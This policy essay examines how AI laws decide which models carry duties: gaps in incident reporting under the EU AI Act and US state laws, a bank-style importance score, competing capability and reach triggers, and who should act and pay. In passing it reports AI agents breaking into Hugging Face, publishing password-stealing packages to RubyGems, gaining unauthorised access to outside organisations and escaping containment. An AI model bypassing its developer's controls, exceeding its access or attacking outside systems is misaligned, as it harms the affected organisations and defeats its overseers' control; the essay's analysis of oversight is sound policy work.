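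Even when a model is on the market, its developer has to report only "serious" incidents. The Act's definition covers deaths, serious injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Property here seems to mean physical objects, so stolen data might not count. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines do not bind courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in but not an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords.

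American state laws have a similar gap. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) found that California, New York and Illinois require developers to report four kinds of incident, three of which count only if they cause actual harm. For one of those three, the harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer may be unable to tell whether this has happened without the investigation that a report is supposed to start.

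凤凰网 reports that McCandlish blamed the compute threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. LawAI is more cautious, because nothing public confirms how much compute OpenAI used for the internal model. If the model fell below the threshold and the law also doesn't require developers to report this kind of break-in, lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would bring the model within the law but still not make its developer disclose the break-in.

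LawAI recommends that California require reports of observable events, such as a model bypassing its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, whether or not anyone is harmed. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's models, including those still in training. Developers would also need reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, because they could otherwise avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. California's governor has ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a new definition of a reportable incident. LawAI's proposed trigger would have applied to the RubyGems incident, two months before the one at Hugging Face, but it cannot replace precautions taken before a first escape.

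The dispute may soon reach a formal decision. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office has sent information requests to OpenAI and to Anthropic, one of whose models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Formal cases could open in December or January, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). A ruling against the research exemption would close part of the gap without new legislation, while a ruling upholding the exemption would give developers a reason to keep their riskiest models in-house, where the public would have the least information about them.

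### How bank regulators score importance

Bank regulators have long used a trigger based on connections. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, designed a score for the largest banks that estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do to the global financial system. The committee deliberately left out how likely the bank is to fail.

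The score has five equally weighted categories. Size is the total of a bank's loans and other exposures. Interconnectedness is how much it owes to other financial institutions and they owe to it. Substitutability covers services that customers would struggle to replace, such as processing payments. Complexity includes derivatives and assets that are hard to value, and cross-border activity covers foreign claims and debts. In each category, regulators calculate the bank's share of the total for a large group of international banks and express it in hundredths of a percentage point. Here is a simplified example for an invented bank:

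| Category | Share of the total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3% | 300 |
| Interconnectedness | 2% | 200 |
| Substitutability | 4% | 400 |
| Complexity | 1% | 100 |
| Cross-border activity | 2.5% | 250 |
| **Average** | | **250** |

A bank that scores 130 or more joins the list of globally important banks and must fund itself with extra capital, which can absorb losses. The requirement is 1% of its risk-weighted assets for a score from 130 to 229, 1.5% from 230 to 329, and more above that. If this bank has $1 trillion in such assets, its 1.5% requirement comes to $15 billion. Reducing its cross-border share from 2.5% to 1.4% would lower its score to 228 and its requirement by $5 billion. Some banks appear to shrink the relevant activities just before the end of the year, when regulators measure them. In 2024, the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead.

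For AI, the most useful categories to borrow are interconnectedness and substitutability, because counts of computing power and users measure neither. A model with 2,000 business customers could be far more important than one with 20 million casual users if those customers were power companies whose agents controlled equipment. A regulator could count the outside systems that a model's agents can act on, and ask essential services how long switching suppliers would take. It would also have to check whether the alternative supplier depends on the same cloud provider. Duties could rise in steps, as they do for banks, so that passing 45 million users would not trigger all of them at once.

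Other parts of the method would work poorly for AI. An unreleased model would score close to zero, however well it could hack. Averaging is a poor way to combine factors that multiply each other's effects, since a model with extreme ability and direct access to a power grid could get a misleadingly low score because it had no ordinary users. The bank score also measures shares of a total, so if every AI developer doubled its connections, their scores would stay the same while the danger grew.

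Capital is a good safeguard for banks because money can cover a financial loss. It could also pay for a day of disrupted office software, but it could not reverse a pandemic. A high score for an AI model would therefore have to trigger other measures, such as backup suppliers, limits on connections or a tested way to shut the model down.

### Three designs for an AI trigger

Lawmakers who want to give infrastructure more weight could replace capability thresholds with measures of reach and connection. They could instead keep capability thresholds and add reach as a separate trigger. A further option is for a capability test to start a review, in which the regulator chooses safeguards according to who can use the model, what it can act on and how good the defences are. The designs treat some cases very differently:

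| Case | Reach only | Capability or reach | Capability starts a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model that can break into well-defended networks | No duties | Capability duties | Review, probably followed by strict containment |
| Same model, offered to 50 vetted security firms | No duties | Same capability duties | Review, probably followed by checks on users |
| Basic image editor on a network with 100 million users | Reach duties | Reach duties | No review |

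If reach alone triggered legal duties, platforms could count their own users, but a developer that supplies its model to other companies may not know how many people use their products, and nobody can count the users of published weights. Large services would bear most of the cost, which is fair if they can afford it. Under the DSA, they pay for their own audits and pay the Commission a supervisory fee. That fee is capped at 0.05% of the provider's worldwide annual net income, so a provider that makes no profit pays no fee, however many users it has. Services publish their user numbers every six months, which was too seldom to keep up with ChatGPT's growth in 2025. A company could try to stay below the threshold by splitting one service into several or disputing who counts as a user. It could also avoid the trigger by keeping a model in-house, which is a serious flaw after the summer's escapes.

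Triggering duties by **either capability or reach** would cover both the unreleased hacking model and the popular image editor. Developers would report test results and platforms would report user numbers, so neither would need the other's data. Regulators could require developers to retest a model's capabilities after any substantial change and platforms to count users every month or quarter. More companies would have to pay for compliance, including some with harmless but popular products.

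Separate thresholds would also miss some dangerous combinations. Suppose duties apply to any model that succeeds at 50% of attempted frauds in a test or has 45 million users. A model with a 45% success rate and 44 million users would be exempt, while one with a 51% success rate and 100 users would not. If harm is proportional to success rate times users, the exempt model could do about 390,000 times as much. Companies would have good reason to stay just below both thresholds. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call conduct between lawful avoidance and illegal evasion "avoision", and expect companies to try it with the AI Act's scope, exemptions and risk categories. A regulator could lower the capability threshold as the number of users rises, but would then need the success rate and user count of every model.

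**Using capability to trigger a review** fits the safeguards most closely to the danger. A regulator could require the hacking model's developer to disconnect its tests from the internet, and allow vetted firms to use the model under supervision. But the regulator would need legal powers to demand test results from the developer, connection records from the firms using the model, and figures on unpatched computers from hospitals. It would also need enough staff to assess this information before it went out of date. The developer could pay a fee for the review, as drug companies do for US approval applications.

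These reviews would need to follow changes in access as well as a fixed timetable, because a change in access can matter as much as a new model. If a company gave an approved agent control of its payment system, the risk could rise immediately. Approval could therefore apply only to stated uses and connections, and lapse when they change. Developers might try to game the review by testing a model poorly, exaggerating outside defences, or promising limited access and later widening it. Independent tests and access logs would make this harder. The image editor would still escape review because it would not meet any threshold for extreme capability. Lawmakers could close that gap by making very wide reach a trigger for review too.

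### Who should act, and who should pay

A trigger determines when a duty begins, but not who should have it. Legal scholars often suggest giving a duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose a model's hacking ability adds $60 million a year to hospitals' losses. The developer could prevent this by having the model refuse all security questions, which would cost honest users $100 million. The hospitals could also prevent it by installing fixes faster, which would cost $15 million. The fixes are the better choice, but hospitals with tight budgets may not be able to pay for them, and the hospitals did not create the new risk.

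The duty to act and the duty to pay can therefore fall on different organisations. Hospitals could install the fixes while a levy on AI developers covered the $15 million. But hospitals might neglect ordinary security if they expected someone else to pay, and a developer that publishes its weights for free may have little revenue to tax. Governments could limit the first problem by funding only specific improvements, and would probably have to cover some of the cost themselves.

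For other harms, one organisation clearly has the most control. Only the developer can contain a model during its tests. A social network controls its own ranking software, so it should be responsible for measuring how far that software spreads forged pictures. A company that uses AI agents decides what they connect to, so it should count those connections and limit them where necessary. It will need the developer's results from tests of how easily the model passes on harmful instructions. The AI Act already requires developers to tell companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limitations. Developers need information in return, because a company that connects thousands of agents to its suppliers may create a danger that the developer never tested for.
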